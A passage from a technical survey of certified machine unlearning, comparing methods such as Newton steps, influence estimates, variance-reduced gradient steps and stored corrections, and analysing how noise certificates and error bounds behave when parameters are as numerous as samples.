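The lower bounds on computing time depend on whether the method has access to the forget set. *When to Forget?* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025) proved the first upper and lower bounds on the computing time of the best possible method without that access, for strongly convex losses. Its phase diagram has a region where adding noise to the old model is enough, one where unlearning takes much less computation than retraining, and one where no method can take less computation than retraining.

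These results are about stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few random samples per step instead of all n − k. Let q = k/n be the fraction of samples removed, and let e be the excess loss on the retained data that the operator will accept, relative to a fixed starting level. Retraining then needs a number of sample gradients proportional to 1/e. The best earlier certified method, which adds noise and fine-tunes on retained samples, needs a number proportional to q²/e². Ignoring constants, this method needs fewer gradients than retraining only if e is larger than q², which is 0.0001 when 1% of the data is removed.

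Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, remove this restriction by using the forget set in every step. They replace the usual gradient of a random retained sample z with

∇ℓ(θ; z) − ∇ℓ(θ̂; z) − (q/(1 − q)) · ∇ℓ(θ̂; u)

where u is a random sample from the forget set. At θ̂ the gradients of the full training set average to zero, so the last two terms cancel on average and the steps still lead to the retrained model. The first two terms nearly cancel as long as θ stays close to θ̂, and the third is small because q is small. The steps are therefore much less noisy than ordinary stochastic ones, and the cost falls to a multiple of q²/e.

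Its ratio to the cost of retraining no longer depends on e. Up to logarithms and constants, it is

κ³ · [1 + d · s² · ln(1/δ)] · (q/(1 − q))²

where s is √(2 ln(2.5/δ))/ε. With d = 1,000, δ = 0.0001, s = 1 and κ = 1, this expression reaches 1 when about 1% of the data has to go. With κ = 10, it does so at about 0.03%. The guarantee therefore covers fairly small forget sets, although the method may do better in practice.

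Van Waerebeke and colleagues trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits and removed between 0.1% and 10% of the samples at random, with a computing budget of ten passes over the data. Their method had a lower excess loss than retraining and an earlier certified method at every size, by a factor of nearly 100 at 0.1%. They measured the distance that the noise had to hide instead of bounding it, so an operator who relied on the theorem would probably need more noise. In a second test with five passes, uncertified methods had a lower excess loss when 10% of the data was removed. The researchers consider unlearning less compelling at 10% and above, and suggest retraining instead.

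Other methods add noise at every step instead of once. *Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses noisy gradient descent for both training and removal, and its certificates extend to some non-convex problems. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that its method takes less computation than retraining for convex losses. At similar accuracy and the same privacy level, the method needed 2% of the gradient computations of the best earlier gradient-based methods with small batches, and 10% when using all the data in each step.

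### Faster updates for small forget sets

Once the inverse Hessian is available, the influence estimate takes about d² operations per request for a model with d parameters. *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (Izzo, Smart and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for linear regression that removes k samples in k²d operations. This is fewer than d² when k is below √d, or about 100 samples when d = 10,000. An exact update of the regression takes kd² operations.

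The projective residual update first computes what the retrained model would predict for each removed sample, without retraining. For a single removed sample with prediction error r, the retrained model's error on that sample is r/(1 − h), where h measures how strongly the sample influences its own prediction. For a group of k samples, solving a k × k system of equations gives the corresponding errors. The method then makes the smallest change to θ̂ that produces the retrained model's predictions on the removed samples.

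The smallest such change is the projection of the true change onto the span of the removed inputs. The update is therefore never further from the retrained model than θ̂ is. Izzo and colleagues also prove that no method whose gradient steps use only the removed inputs can come closer.

The update's accuracy depends on the retained data. In a model with two parameters, where the removed input weights both equally, the update is exact if the retained data have the same curvature along both axes. If the curvatures are 1 and 100, the true change is almost entirely along the flatter axis, and the update misses 70% of it.

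The projective update handles outliers much better than the influence estimate does. It captures all of the change along the outlier's own direction, while the influence estimate misses most of the change along a direction where the outlier supplies most of the curvature. Izzo and colleagues tested a similar case by giving the forget set an artificial feature that perfectly predicts its labels and measuring how much of that feature's weight each method removed. Their analysis covers a single batch with k much smaller than d.

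Qiao and colleagues reduce the work per request even further, to kd operations, by preparing a correction for every training sample in advance. They compare the original training run with one that has the same starting point and the same batches but lacks one sample. Let D_t be the difference between the two runs after step t. With step size η and batch Hessian H_t, the difference changes approximately as

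D_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t) D_t

and gains a multiple of the removed sample's gradient whenever that sample is in the batch. Following this rule to the end of training gives one correction vector per sample, and the operator removes k samples by adding up their vectors. Preparation takes about n²d operations and the vectors take up nd numbers. No step inverts a Hessian, so the method also works for models that are not convex or not fully trained.

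The error bound is proportional to kρⁿ for some ρ below 1, but ρⁿ need not be small, so the bound is not necessarily better than the Newton step's k²/n². The theorem assumes that the step size η shrinks geometrically. Each step multiplies old differences by 1 − ηλ, which approaches 1 as η goes to zero, so a single ρ that holds for every step must be very close to 1.

The measured advantage is modest. After removing 30% of the samples from a logistic regression on MNIST, Qiao and colleagues found an error of 0.210, against 0.247 for both the Newton step and the influence estimate. The last two errors agree to five decimal places, although they should differ clearly with so many samples removed. Both may come mostly from a shared cause, such as incomplete training, which breaks the assumption that the gradient at θ̂ is zero.

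The methods differ much more in speed. The table shows the total running times for removing 20% of the samples one at a time from the same kind of model.

| | Newton step | Influence estimate | Stored corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 2,550 s | 2,550 s | 220 s |
| All removals | 509 s | 23 s | 0.007 s |
| Storage | 0.23 GB | 0.23 GB | 0.03 GB |
| Test accuracy, against retraining | −1.5 points | −1.5 points | −0.25 points |

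Qiao and colleagues report a 93,376-fold speed-up over retraining, which implies about 680 seconds of retraining in total, with a new run after every removal. The storage figure suggests a training set of roughly 1,000 samples, so removing 20% would take about 200 runs of 3.4 seconds each. An operator who received all 200 requests together could retrain once in less time than it took to prepare the corrections. The storage advantage also depends on the small training set. For all 60,000 MNIST training images, the corrections would take up about 1.9 GB, while the Hessian would still take up 0.23 GB.

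### Protecting against a weaker attacker

The usual certificate compares the updated model with one retrained on all the retained data. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, argue that this standard is stricter than necessary, because an attacker can steal only what the system still holds. They cite a 2025 proof that exact unlearning of linear classifiers in the usual sense requires storing the entire data set. Their definition requires the system, including everything it stores, to look as if it had been trained on a fixed subset of the data minus the forget set.

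One method for linear classification goes through the samples in order and keeps a sample only if those already kept cover its direction poorly. The model is a regression on this core set. Removing any other sample requires no computation, since the model never used it. Removing a core-set sample takes d² operations and gives exactly the regression on the rest of the core set. This would not count as unlearning under the usual definition, because a system trained without that sample might have kept another one in its place.

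The core set contains on the order of d·n^a·log n samples, where the operator chooses a between 0 and 1. With n = 1,000,000, d = 10 and a = 0.5, that is about 138,000 samples if the constant factor is 1, so about six out of seven random deletion requests fall outside the core set and need no work. With d = 100, the formula gives a number larger than n and no longer guarantees a saving.

Removal stays exact for any k, but the accuracy guarantee covers only on the order of n^a/(d·log n) core-set removals. In the example with d = 10, that is about seven core-set removals, or about 50 random removals in total. Lu and colleagues still found in experiments that the method was faster and needed less memory than sharded retraining, the Newton step and exact retraining, at comparable accuracy.

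### Where another method takes over

The table gives the worst-case error and the approximate work and storage for one batch of k removals. The work excludes anything the operator can prepare before the request.

| Method | Error | Work per request | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | None | T₀(n − k)d | Data |
| Sharded retraining | None for the sharded model | Full retraining × [1 − (1 − 1/S)^k] | Data, S models and their saved states |
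| Influence estimate | Grows as k² | d² + kd | d² |
| Newton step | Grows as k² | d³ + kd² | d² |
| T gradient steps from θ̂ | Grows as kγ^T | T(n − k)d | Data |
| Projective update, linear regression | Part of the change outside the removed inputs' directions | k²d | About nd |
| Stored corrections | Proved bound kρⁿ | kd | nd |
| Core set | None for the core-set model | d² per core-set sample, otherwise none | Core set and d² |

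To estimate where the choice of method changes, suppose a model has n = 1,000,000, d = 1,000 and a strong penalty of λ = 0.1. The total curvature per sample is at most 1, so κ is at most 10. For each sample, the gradient has length at most 1, the loss has curvature at most 0.9, and the Hessian of the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The retrained parameters have length 1, and the operator will accept an error of 0.0001. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, this requires a noise vector of length 0.014, or 1.4% of the length of the parameters.

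The starting distance is then at most k/100,000, the Newton step's error is at most 500(k/n)², and the influence estimate's error is at most 590(k/n)². Comparing each with 0.0001 gives the middle column below. The last column assumes that the forget set's gradients partly cancel, so that their sum g is a tenth of its maximum length. The operator can check this by computing g before choosing a method.

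| Method that needs the least work on request | g at its maximum | g a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|
| Old model with noise, no update | k up to 10 | k up to 100 |
| Influence estimate | up to 410 | up to 2,700 |
| Newton step | up to 450 | up to 4,500 |
| Gradient steps from θ̂ | up to 100,000 | any larger k |
| Retraining from scratch | above 100,000 | never |

At k = 1,000 in the middle column, gradient descent from the old model takes 23 steps and retraining from zero takes 46. At k = 100,000, both take 46. A second Newton step would keep the error below 0.0001 up to k = 3,000, but computing the new Hessian takes as much work as 1,000 gradient steps. At k = 1,000, the second step would save work only if κ were above about 430. Gradient descent can also start from the result of one Newton step, in which case 9 steps are enough at k = 1,000.

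These figures include only the work done after a request arrives. Building the first Hessian takes nd², or 10¹², operations, about as many as 22 complete retrainings in this example. An operator who expects a single batch of removals and can wait for the result would do better to retrain, even at k = 1. The influence estimate and the Newton step are worth using if requests must be handled quickly, or if gradient descent converges so slowly that one retraining takes thousands of steps. A small λ can slow gradient descent that much, but it also weakens the worst-case guarantees for both estimates.

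## When parameters are as numerous as samples: one Newton step or two, 2025

The last example had a thousand samples for every parameter. Many models have far fewer, including the Enron and Dogfish classifiers of Koh and colleagues. Two research groups that share several members have studied whether a Newton step followed by noise still produces a usable certified model in such cases. Zou, Auddy and colleagues concluded in *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime* (2025) that one step fails even for k = 1, but Pandey, Auddy and colleagues proved in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2026, first circulated in 2025) that one step is enough.

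The number of Newton steps required affects both computing time and the data an operator needs. An operator who has stored the Hessian can take one step without the retained samples, but needs them for a second.

### The proportional regime

In the proportional regime, the number of samples n and the number of parameters d grow together at a fixed ratio, for example two samples per parameter. More samples always come with more parameters to estimate, so the data never determine every parameter precisely. In classical theory they eventually do, because d stays fixed while n grows.

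Both papers cover models that predict from the product x·θ, such as linear and logistic regression. They scale the problem so that predictions keep a sensible size as d grows:

- The entries of each input x have a variance of order 1/d, so x has a length of about 1.
- The true parameters are each of order 1, so the whole vector has a length of about √d.
- The product x·θ is then of order 1.

This scaling also fixes the size of the penalty. The squared lengths of the n inputs add up to about n and spread over d directions, so the data's total curvature in a typical direction is of order n/d, which is constant. The penalty's total curvature nλ should be constant too. If it grew, it would swamp the data, and if it shrank, it would stop mattering. So λ has to be of order 1/n. (Rubinstein and Hopkins' value of d/n is the same rule for inputs with variance one.)

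Because the total curvature no longer grows with n, a single sample's share of the curvature along its own input stays fixed as the data set grows. The influence estimate misses roughly that share of the change. In one of Zou and colleagues' simulated logistic regressions, with n = 1,800 and d = 2,000, the shares average about 18%. The influence estimate should fall short by about that much for a typical single removal, compared with 0.1% in the earlier mean example with 1,000 samples. The Newton step avoids this error by leaving out the removed sample's curvature.

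### Why the 2021 bound grows with n

Sekhari and colleagues bounded the Newton step's error by 2ML²k²/(λ³n²), and their conclusions treat L, M and λ as constants. Zou and colleagues argue that L and M do stay of order 1 in the proportional regime but λ does not. The loss of one sample curves only along that sample's input. In every other direction its curvature comes from the penalty, so its strong convexity constant is λ, which is of order 1/n. Substituting this gives a bound of order

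k²n

For n = 10,000 and k = 1, that is 10,000, while the whole parameter vector has a length of only about 100.

The classical bound was also useless in the earlier example with 100 parameters and a million samples, but mainly because its proof ignored the curvature that the data add to the loss. Accounting for that curvature helps less here. If d exceeds n, the data add no curvature in some directions, and in the others their curvature is only of the same order as the penalty's.

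Excess risk, which Sekhari and colleagues used to define deletion capacity, is also a problem here. Even an exactly retrained model stays a fixed amount worse than the best possible parameters, because there are never enough samples to find them. If that amount exceeds 0.01, the deletion capacity is zero even without added noise. Zou and colleagues therefore use the expected difference in loss between the unlearned and retrained models, and call an unlearning method accurate if this difference goes to zero as n and d grow.

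### A better bound for one step

Zou and colleagues assume normally distributed inputs, a convex loss whose derivatives don't grow too fast, and a smooth, strongly convex penalty, which excludes the ℓ₁ penalty. Their bound on the error after one Newton step improves on the classical argument in two places.

The first is the length of the step. In high dimensions, two random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the gradients of k removed samples add up to a vector of length about √k instead of k. Since the curvature is of order 1, the removal effect is also of order √k. Up to logarithmic factors, this holds even for the worst forget set.

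The second is the change in the Hessian along the step, which makes the Newton step inexact. In these models, the Hessian of the loss changes only to the extent that the predictions for the retained samples change. The removed inputs are independent of the retained samples and of the model trained on them, so removing one sample shifts the prediction for a given retained sample by only about 1/√n, and removing k samples shifts it by at most about k/√n.

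The gradient left after the step is roughly the change in the Hessian multiplied by the length of the step, or k/√n times √k. Up to logarithmic factors, this gives

‖Newton step − θ̂₋ₖ‖ ≤ √(k³/n)

For n = 10,000 and k = 1 the bound is 0.01, a million times smaller than the 2021 bound.

Each further Newton step squares the error, so after t steps the bound is

(k³/n)^(2^(t−2))

The table shows its size for n = 1,000,000, without constants and logarithms.

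| k | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 10⁻¹² |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Once k reaches n^(1/3), which is 100 here, further Newton steps no longer reduce the bound, so the theorem requires k to grow more slowly than n^(1/3). Above that rate, the proof does not guarantee that the original model is close enough to the retrained one for Newton's method to converge quickly.

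### How the error grew in simulations

Zou and colleagues measured these errors in logistic regressions with 904 to 5,705 parameters and 0.5 to 2 samples per parameter. With k = 1, the one-step error fell as 1/√n, matching the bound. The two-step error fell as 1/n^1.5, faster than the 1/n in their theorem. The removal effect did not shrink as n grew.

They then varied k from 1 to 400, first on simulated data with n = 1,800 and d = 2,000, then on IMDB film reviews with n = 25,000 and d = 12,610.

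| | Proved upper bound | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | √k | √k |
| Error after one step | k^(3/2) | k |
| Error after two steps | k³ | k² |

The proved exponents may therefore be too high, and Zou and colleagues leave the discrepancy unresolved. It may come from extending the analysis from one removed sample to k. The bound allows the k shifts in a retained sample's prediction to add up to k/√n, but if their signs are mixed, they add up to only about √(k/n). Multiplying √(k/n) by the step length √k gives an error of k/√n, which matches the measurements. The proved and measured exponents also need not agree because the measured errors are averages, while the theorem covers the worst forget set.

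These trends continued far beyond the range of the theorem. For n = 1,800, n^(1/3) is about 12, but the errors followed a steady power law up to k = 400, or 22% of the data. If the measured dependence on k and on n still holds when both vary, the error of one Newton step relative to the removal effect grows as √(k/n), so it would depend on the fraction of data removed. The limit at n^(1/3) would then be an artifact of the proof.

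The IMDB model is a milder test than its size suggests because its strong penalty made it behave as if it had only about 1,500 free parameters, or one for every 17 samples.

### How Laplace noise enlarges the error

The one-step error is small, so the case against one step depends on the noise. Zou and colleagues use the strict form of certified removal, with δ = 0. They add isotropic Laplace noise, whose density at a vector b is proportional to

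exp(−(ε/r)‖b‖)

Moving the centre of this distribution by a distance r changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε. Zou and colleagues prove that the noise provides the certificate if and only if the approximation error is at most r for every forget set of up to k samples.

The noise vector is very long. Its density is highest at zero, but there is far more room at a distance: the volume of a thin shell grows as its radius to the power d − 1. Most of the probability lies where the decay of the density catches up with the growth in volume, at a radius of about

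d · r/ε

A new input has length 1 and points in a direction unrelated to b, so the noise changes the prediction x·θ by about ‖b‖/√d, or

√d · r/ε

After one Newton step, r is √(k³/n). Because d is proportional to n, the factor √d cancels the 1/√n, and the prediction error is of order k^(3/2)/ε. It doesn't shrink as n grows, even for k = 1. After two steps, r is k³/n and the prediction error is of order k³/(√n·ε), which shrinks as n grows if k is fixed.

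For n = d = 10,000, k = 1 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, r is 0.01 after one step and the noise vector has length 100, the same as the parameter vector. The noise changes predictions by about 1, which is as large as the predictions. After a second step, r is 0.0001, the noise has length 1, and predictions change by about 0.01.

The theorem contains another factor of √k to cover the worst forget set. With α = log(k + 1)/log n, the number of steps must satisfy

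t > 1 + log₂((1 + α)/(1 − 3α))

For k = 1 the right side is slightly above 1, so the theorem requires two steps.

This result does not prove that one step fails, because the error can be small even if its upper bound stays large. Zou and colleagues state that their conclusion depends on the bound being sharp. The bound cannot be sharp for every model they cover, since their assumptions include least squares with a squared penalty on the parameters, for which one Newton step is exact at any k and needs no noise.

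In simulations of logistic regression, the one-step error fell only as 1/√n, too slowly to offset the factor √d. When Zou and colleagues added noise with ε = 0.1, it badly distorted the one-step model, while the two-step model's loss came closer to the retrained model's as d grew. The constants in the theorem were too large or too hard to compute, so they set the noise from the largest error among 100 random forget sets, scaled up to allow for the sets they had not tested. The noisy models therefore illustrate how much noise a certificate would need, but they have no proven certificate themselves.

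### One step with Gaussian noise

Pandey and colleagues start from the same one-step error bound, √(k³/n), but add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = r/ε to each coordinate. They also no longer require the inputs to follow a normal distribution, as long as extreme values are about as rare as they would be under one. Auddy, Zou and Maleki worked on both papers.

The Gaussian noise vector has a length of √d·r/ε, shorter than the Laplace noise by a factor of √d. Its effect on a prediction is also smaller by that factor:

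| | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the noise vector | d·r/ε | √d·r/ε |
| Change in a prediction | √d·r/ε | r/ε |
| After one Newton step | k^(3/2)/ε | k^(3/2)/(√n·ε) |
| After two Newton steps | k³/(√n·ε) | k³/(n·ε) |

In the example with n = d = 10,000, one step with Gaussian noise changes predictions by about 0.01, the same as two steps with Laplace noise. Pandey and colleagues' bound on the difference in loss, including the extra √k for the worst forget set, is of order k²/√n, so one step is enough if k grows more slowly than n^(1/4).

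The next table gives the limit on k for each number of steps, with its value at n = 1,000,000 in brackets. Pandey and colleagues proved the one-step Gaussian limit. The other Gaussian limits come from combining Zou and colleagues' error bound with Gaussian noise in the same way.

| Newton steps | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No k | n^(1/4) (32) |
| 2 | n^(1/7) (7) | n^(2/7) (52) |
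| 3 | n^(3/13) (24) | n^(4/13) (70) |
| Any number | n^(1/3) (100) | n^(1/3) (100) |

Even the highest limit is only 0.01% of the data at n = 1,000,000. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that when requests arrive one after another, the maximum number of steps is one, two or three, depending on the guarantee.

Pandey and colleagues compared Laplace and Gaussian noise after one Newton step in simulated logistic regressions with n = d between 500 and 5,000. With Laplace noise, the difference in loss from the retrained model stayed the same as d grew, for k = 1, 5 and 10. With Gaussian noise, it fell roughly as 1/√d for all three values of k. At fixed d, it grew as about k^1.4, more slowly than the k² in the theorem. For k above 1, they tested 1,000 random forget sets, so they may have missed the worst ones.

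They also removed single samples from models trained on real data. On IMDB reviews, with 1,579 samples and 3,161 parameters, Gaussian noise gave a clearly smaller error. On MNIST, with 1,200 samples and 784 parameters, both kinds of noise performed about equally badly. The average difference in loss was above 3, while assigning probability one half to every label gives a loss of 0.69.

The older certificate also permits Gaussian noise when δ is small but positive, so the improvement from d to √d does not require the new Gaussian certificate. Guo and colleagues had already found the same difference between δ = 0 and δ > 0 in 2020. The noise has to be 4.34 times larger at δ = 0.0001, but this factor does not grow with d. One Newton step would therefore be enough under the older certificate too, and the disagreement is about whether to insist on δ = 0.

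### What each certificate promises

Pandey and colleagues call their criterion Gaussian certifiability. It uses the same comparison as Kuang and Xia's certificate, with two normal variables that have variance 1 and means 0 and ε. This comparison exactly describes the protection that Gaussian noise provides, in any number of dimensions.

The same value of ε means different things in the two certificates. The table shows how often the inspector's test for traces of the removed data can flag an unlearned model when ε = 1, at different false-alarm rates on retrained models.

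| False alarms | Strict certificate (δ = 0) | Gaussian certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.6% | 26% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 9.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.027% | 0.33% |

Under the strict certificate, the test flags unlearned models at most 2.7 times as often as retrained ones. Under the Gaussian certificate, the ratio is 5 in the first row and 33 in the last, and it keeps growing as the test becomes more selective. Doubling the Gaussian noise lowers the share of unlearned models flagged in the first row to 12.6%, slightly below the strict limit, but no amount of Gaussian noise bounds the ratio for all tests.

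An operator who chooses the Gaussian certificate gives up protection against rare, very revealing outcomes. With ε = 1, about one release in 50,000 produces a model that is more than 100 times as likely under unlearning as under retraining. People with especially sensitive data may object to even that small risk.

The strict certificate gives an operator extra protection that hardly anyone can observe. With Laplace noise, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio reaches ε only if the noise points straight along the line between the two models. In d = 10,000 dimensions, the noise is almost always nearly perpendicular to that line, and the logarithm is typically about ε/√d, or 0.01 for ε = 1. An inspector with a 5% false-alarm rate would then flag about 5.1% of the unlearned models, although the certificate allows up to 13.6%. Pandey and colleagues make the related point that, in many dimensions,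 a broad class of noise distributions protects data in almost the same way as Gaussian noise, and they conclude that a certificate should match Gaussian noise.

The experiments compare both kinds of noise at the same ε, so the Laplace models have a stronger guarantee. A fairer comparison would narrow the gap by a constant factor but would not change how the errors depend on d.

An operator who still has the retained data can reasonably take a second Newton step to get the strict certificate. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, retraining by Newton's method took between 4 and 20 steps, so two steps save at least half the computation. An operator who has deleted the retained data and kept only the Hessian can't take the second step. In that case, Gaussian noise is the better choice for a model such as logistic regression.

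Both certificates cover only typical data sets. With a small probability φ, which goes to zero as n and d grow, the data are unusual enough that the error exceeds r for some forget set. Zou and colleagues allow these exceptions because a value of r that covered every possible data set would grow without limit. Checking whether a particular data set is an exception would require retraining without each possible forget set. The proofs that φ is small also assume inputs without extreme outliers, and outliers are often the samples whose removal changes a model most.

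## Matching upper and lower bounds for random and worst-case removals, 2025 to 2026

Zou and colleagues proved that the error of one Newton step grows no faster than k^(3/2), but in their simulations it grew only linearly in k. Settling this discrepancy requires a lower bound of the same order as the upper bound. Rubinstein and Hopkins proved matching upper and lower bounds for logistic regression with normally distributed inputs, in work they first circulated in December 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The bounds also explain when the Newton step is much more accurate than the influence estimate.

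### Curvature near the Newton step is enough

The classical proof converts the leftover gradient into a distance by dividing by the lowest curvature anywhere, which is zero in logistic regression without a penalty. Some earlier proofs required curvature only around the retrained model, or on the line from the original model to it, but the retrained model's location is unknown before retraining. Rubinstein and Hopkins instead use the curvature in a region around the Newton step, which the operator has already computed.

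As before, A(θ) is the Hessian of the retained loss, A is its value at the original model, and Δ = A⁻¹g is the change that the Newton step makes. Choose a radius R and define two numbers:

- s is the greatest length of the vector [A(θ̂ + tΔ) − A]Δ for t between 0 and 1.
- c is the lowest curvature of the retained loss, in any direction, at any point within distance R of the Newton step.

If s/c is smaller than R, the retained loss has a local minimum within distance s/c of the Newton step. For a convex loss, that minimum is the retrained model, so

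‖Newton step − θ̂₋ₖ‖ ≤ s/c

One of the proof's two parts bounds the gradient left after the step, as in the classical argument. That gradient is the average of [A(θ̂ + tΔ) − A]Δ over the step, so its length is at most s.

The other part shows that a minimum must be nearby. Along any straight line from the Newton step, the slope of the loss is at least −s at the start and rises by at least c per unit of distance. After a distance x, the slope is at least cx − s, which is positive once x exceeds s/c, so the loss keeps rising from there to the edge of the ball of radius R. The lowest point in the ball therefore lies within s/c of the Newton step. Since s/c is smaller than R, this point is not on the edge of the ball, so it is a local minimum.

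The proof does not assume that the retrained model is close. It also requires a weaker condition on the Hessian than the classical proof does, because s measures only how the Hessian's effect on Δ changes. Even a large change in the Hessian does not affect s if it is confined to directions the step does not move in.

In the one-parameter logistic regression with 800 samples labelled 1 and 200 labelled 0, removing ten samples with label 0 gives a Newton step of length 0.0505. Along this step, the retained curvature falls from 158.4 to 153.6, so s is about 0.24. With R = 0.01, c is 152.7 and the bound is 0.0016, twice the actual error of 0.0008. The classical bound was 0.00084 when the curvature between the original and retrained models was known, but about 3,000 when it wasn't.

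Setting R = 1 doubles the bound to 0.0033 because the ball then contains flatter regions. With R = 0.001, the theorem gives no bound, since s/c is larger than R.

### The Newton step's error is the square of the removal effect

Rubinstein and Hopkins turn s and c into rates by analysing a simple case. The d entries of each input are independent normal variables with variance one, and there is no penalty. The best parameters θ* have length of order 1. The labels need not follow a logistic model. Both k and d must be far below √n, but the proofs don't limit the size of k relative to d. The rates below omit constants and powers of log n.

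In this case the retained loss has curvature of order n in every direction near the Newton step, so c is of order n. The Hessian also changes by an amount of order n per unit of distance. Over a step of length ‖Δ‖ it changes by n‖Δ‖, and multiplying by Δ once more gives s = n‖Δ‖². Dividing by c leaves

Newton step's error ≤ ‖Δ‖²

The lower bound requires a proof that the gradient left after the Newton step can't cancel out. The curvature of the logistic loss, p(1 − p), shrinks as predictions become more extreme, and scaling up all the parameters makes every prediction more extreme. The third derivatives therefore have a consistent sign along θ̂, whatever the direction of Δ, which leaves a gradient of at least order n‖Δ‖² along θ̂. Since the curvature is at most of order n everywhere, the distance to the retrained model is at least of order ‖Δ‖². The leftover gradient's sign also means that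 scaling the parameters up slightly would still lower the retained loss, so the Newton step tends to leave the model a little less confident than retraining would.

In the one-parameter example, the Newton step's error is roughly proportional to the square of the true change. The errors at k = 10, 20 and 100 were 0.00079, 0.0033 and 0.138, and dividing them by the squares of the true changes gives 0.30, 0.30 and 0.29. The lower bound applies only when θ* has a length of order 1, which excludes cases such as the earlier one with 500 samples of each label, where the Newton step was almost exact.

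The rates now depend only on how far the removal moves the model. One sample's gradient is (p − y)x, where y is the label, and it has a length of about √d. The gradients of k random samples point in nearly unrelated directions, so their sum has a length of about √(kd). Dividing by the curvature n gives

removal effect, random: √(kd)/n

Now let someone choose the forget set. They can pick a direction and take k samples whose gradients all lean the same way along it. Each gradient has a length of √d, but its component in any one chosen direction is only of order 1, so the aligned parts add up to k and not to k√d, as the classical bound assumes. The largest removal effect is therefore

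removal effect, worst case: (k + √(kd))/n

Squaring both gives the Newton step's error:

- random removal: kd/n²
- worst-case removal: (k² + kd)/n²

Choosing the worst samples therefore raises the order of the error only when k exceeds d, because for smaller forget sets the gradients of randomly chosen samples sum to a vector about as long as in the worst case.

### Why the influence estimate is less accurate

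The influence estimate differs from the Newton step by H⁻¹CΔ, so the gap depends on the forget set's share of the curvature. A random forget set has two effects on that share. Each removed sample has curvature of order d along its own input, which is a share of d/n. The other removed samples together add curvature of about k in every direction, a share of k/n. The influence estimate therefore misses a fraction of about (k + d)/n of the change. Multiplying by the removal effect gives the gap for random removal:

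(k^(3/2)d^(1/2) + k^(1/2)d^(3/2))/n²

For the worst case, the corresponding rate is

(k² + k^(1/2)d^(3/2))/n²

The shortfall in the mean example was k/n. The d/n term is new and does not vanish when k = 1. It comes from the length of the inputs. With many parameters, one sample can supply a noticeable share of the curvature in its own direction, even though it is only one of n.

For random removal, dividing the gap by the Newton step's error gives

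√(k/d) + √(d/k)

This ratio is large when k is much smaller or much larger than d, and smallest when k = d. The table uses n = 1,000,000 and d = 100. It lists errors relative to the removal effect, which are (k + d)/n for the influence estimate and √(kd)/n for the Newton step.

| Random removal | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
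| Newton step's error | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Gap to influence estimate | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Gap divided by Newton step's error | 10 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Relative error, Newton step | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.01% |
| Relative error, influence estimate | 0.010% | 0.011% | 0.020% |

Both estimates are very accurate here. Going from one removal to a hundred only doubles the influence estimate's relative error but increases the Newton step's tenfold, so the Newton step loses most of its advantage by k = 100.

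The rates omit constants, so the factor of 2 in the last column means little. Rubinstein and Hopkins get upper and lower bounds on the influence estimate's error by adding the Newton step's error to the gap and subtracting it from the gap. If the gap and the Newton step's error are of the same order, the lower bound can be zero, so their theorem doesn't prove that the Newton step is better near k = d.

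In the worst case, the Newton step has a clear advantage over the influence function only when k is well below d. The gap between the two estimates is then larger than the Newton step's error by a factor of √(d/k). For k above d, the gap and the Newton step's error are both of order k²/n², and either estimate can have a relative error of order k/n. With a random forget set of that size, the Newton step's relative error would be of order √(kd)/n.

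### What the worst-case rate means for noise

A certificate must cover every forget set of up to k samples, so the noise must follow the worst-case rate. At n = 1,000,000, d = 100 and k = 100, that rate is 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the hidden constants were 1, the usual formula with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 would give a noise vector of length about 9 × 10⁻⁷, less than 1% of the largest removal effect. Under the classical bound with λ = d/n, the noise vector would have a length in the tens of millions.

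An operator can't yet use the smaller figure, because the rates contain unspecified constants and logarithms and hold with high probability over normally distributed data. A usable certificate would need explicit limits on s and c that hold for the operator's own data and every permitted forget set. Rubinstein and Hopkins don't prove such limits, though they name unlearning as an important application and hope their analysis will lead to better algorithms.

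The rate also gives an estimate of deletion capacity. Gaussian noise has a length of about √d times the error, so for k above d its length is of order √d·k²/n². This stays small as long as k is below a constant times n/d^(1/4), the capacity that Sekhari and colleagues found. They treated the largest single-sample gradient as a constant, whereas here it grows as √d. The new rate gives the same capacity without that assumption, but only by extrapolation, since n/d^(1/4) is far above √n in this setting.

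### Extrapolating to as many parameters as samples

Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the random-removal rates hold well beyond the range they prove, up to k and d equal to some fixed fraction of n. The following comparison relies on this conjecture and extrapolates further by setting d close to n. Once d exceeds half of n, a linear model can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, so logistic regression has no minimum without a penalty.

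Zou and colleagues work in this regime and use a penalty. Their input scaling makes all distances between parameters larger by a factor of about √n. The table gives the result on their scale, for d = n and k much smaller than n.

| Random removal | Rate | At d = n | On the scale of Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | √(kd)/n | √(k/n) | √k |
| Gap between the estimates | (k + d)√(kd)/n² | √(k/n) | √k |
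| Newton step's error | kd/n² | k/n | k/√n |

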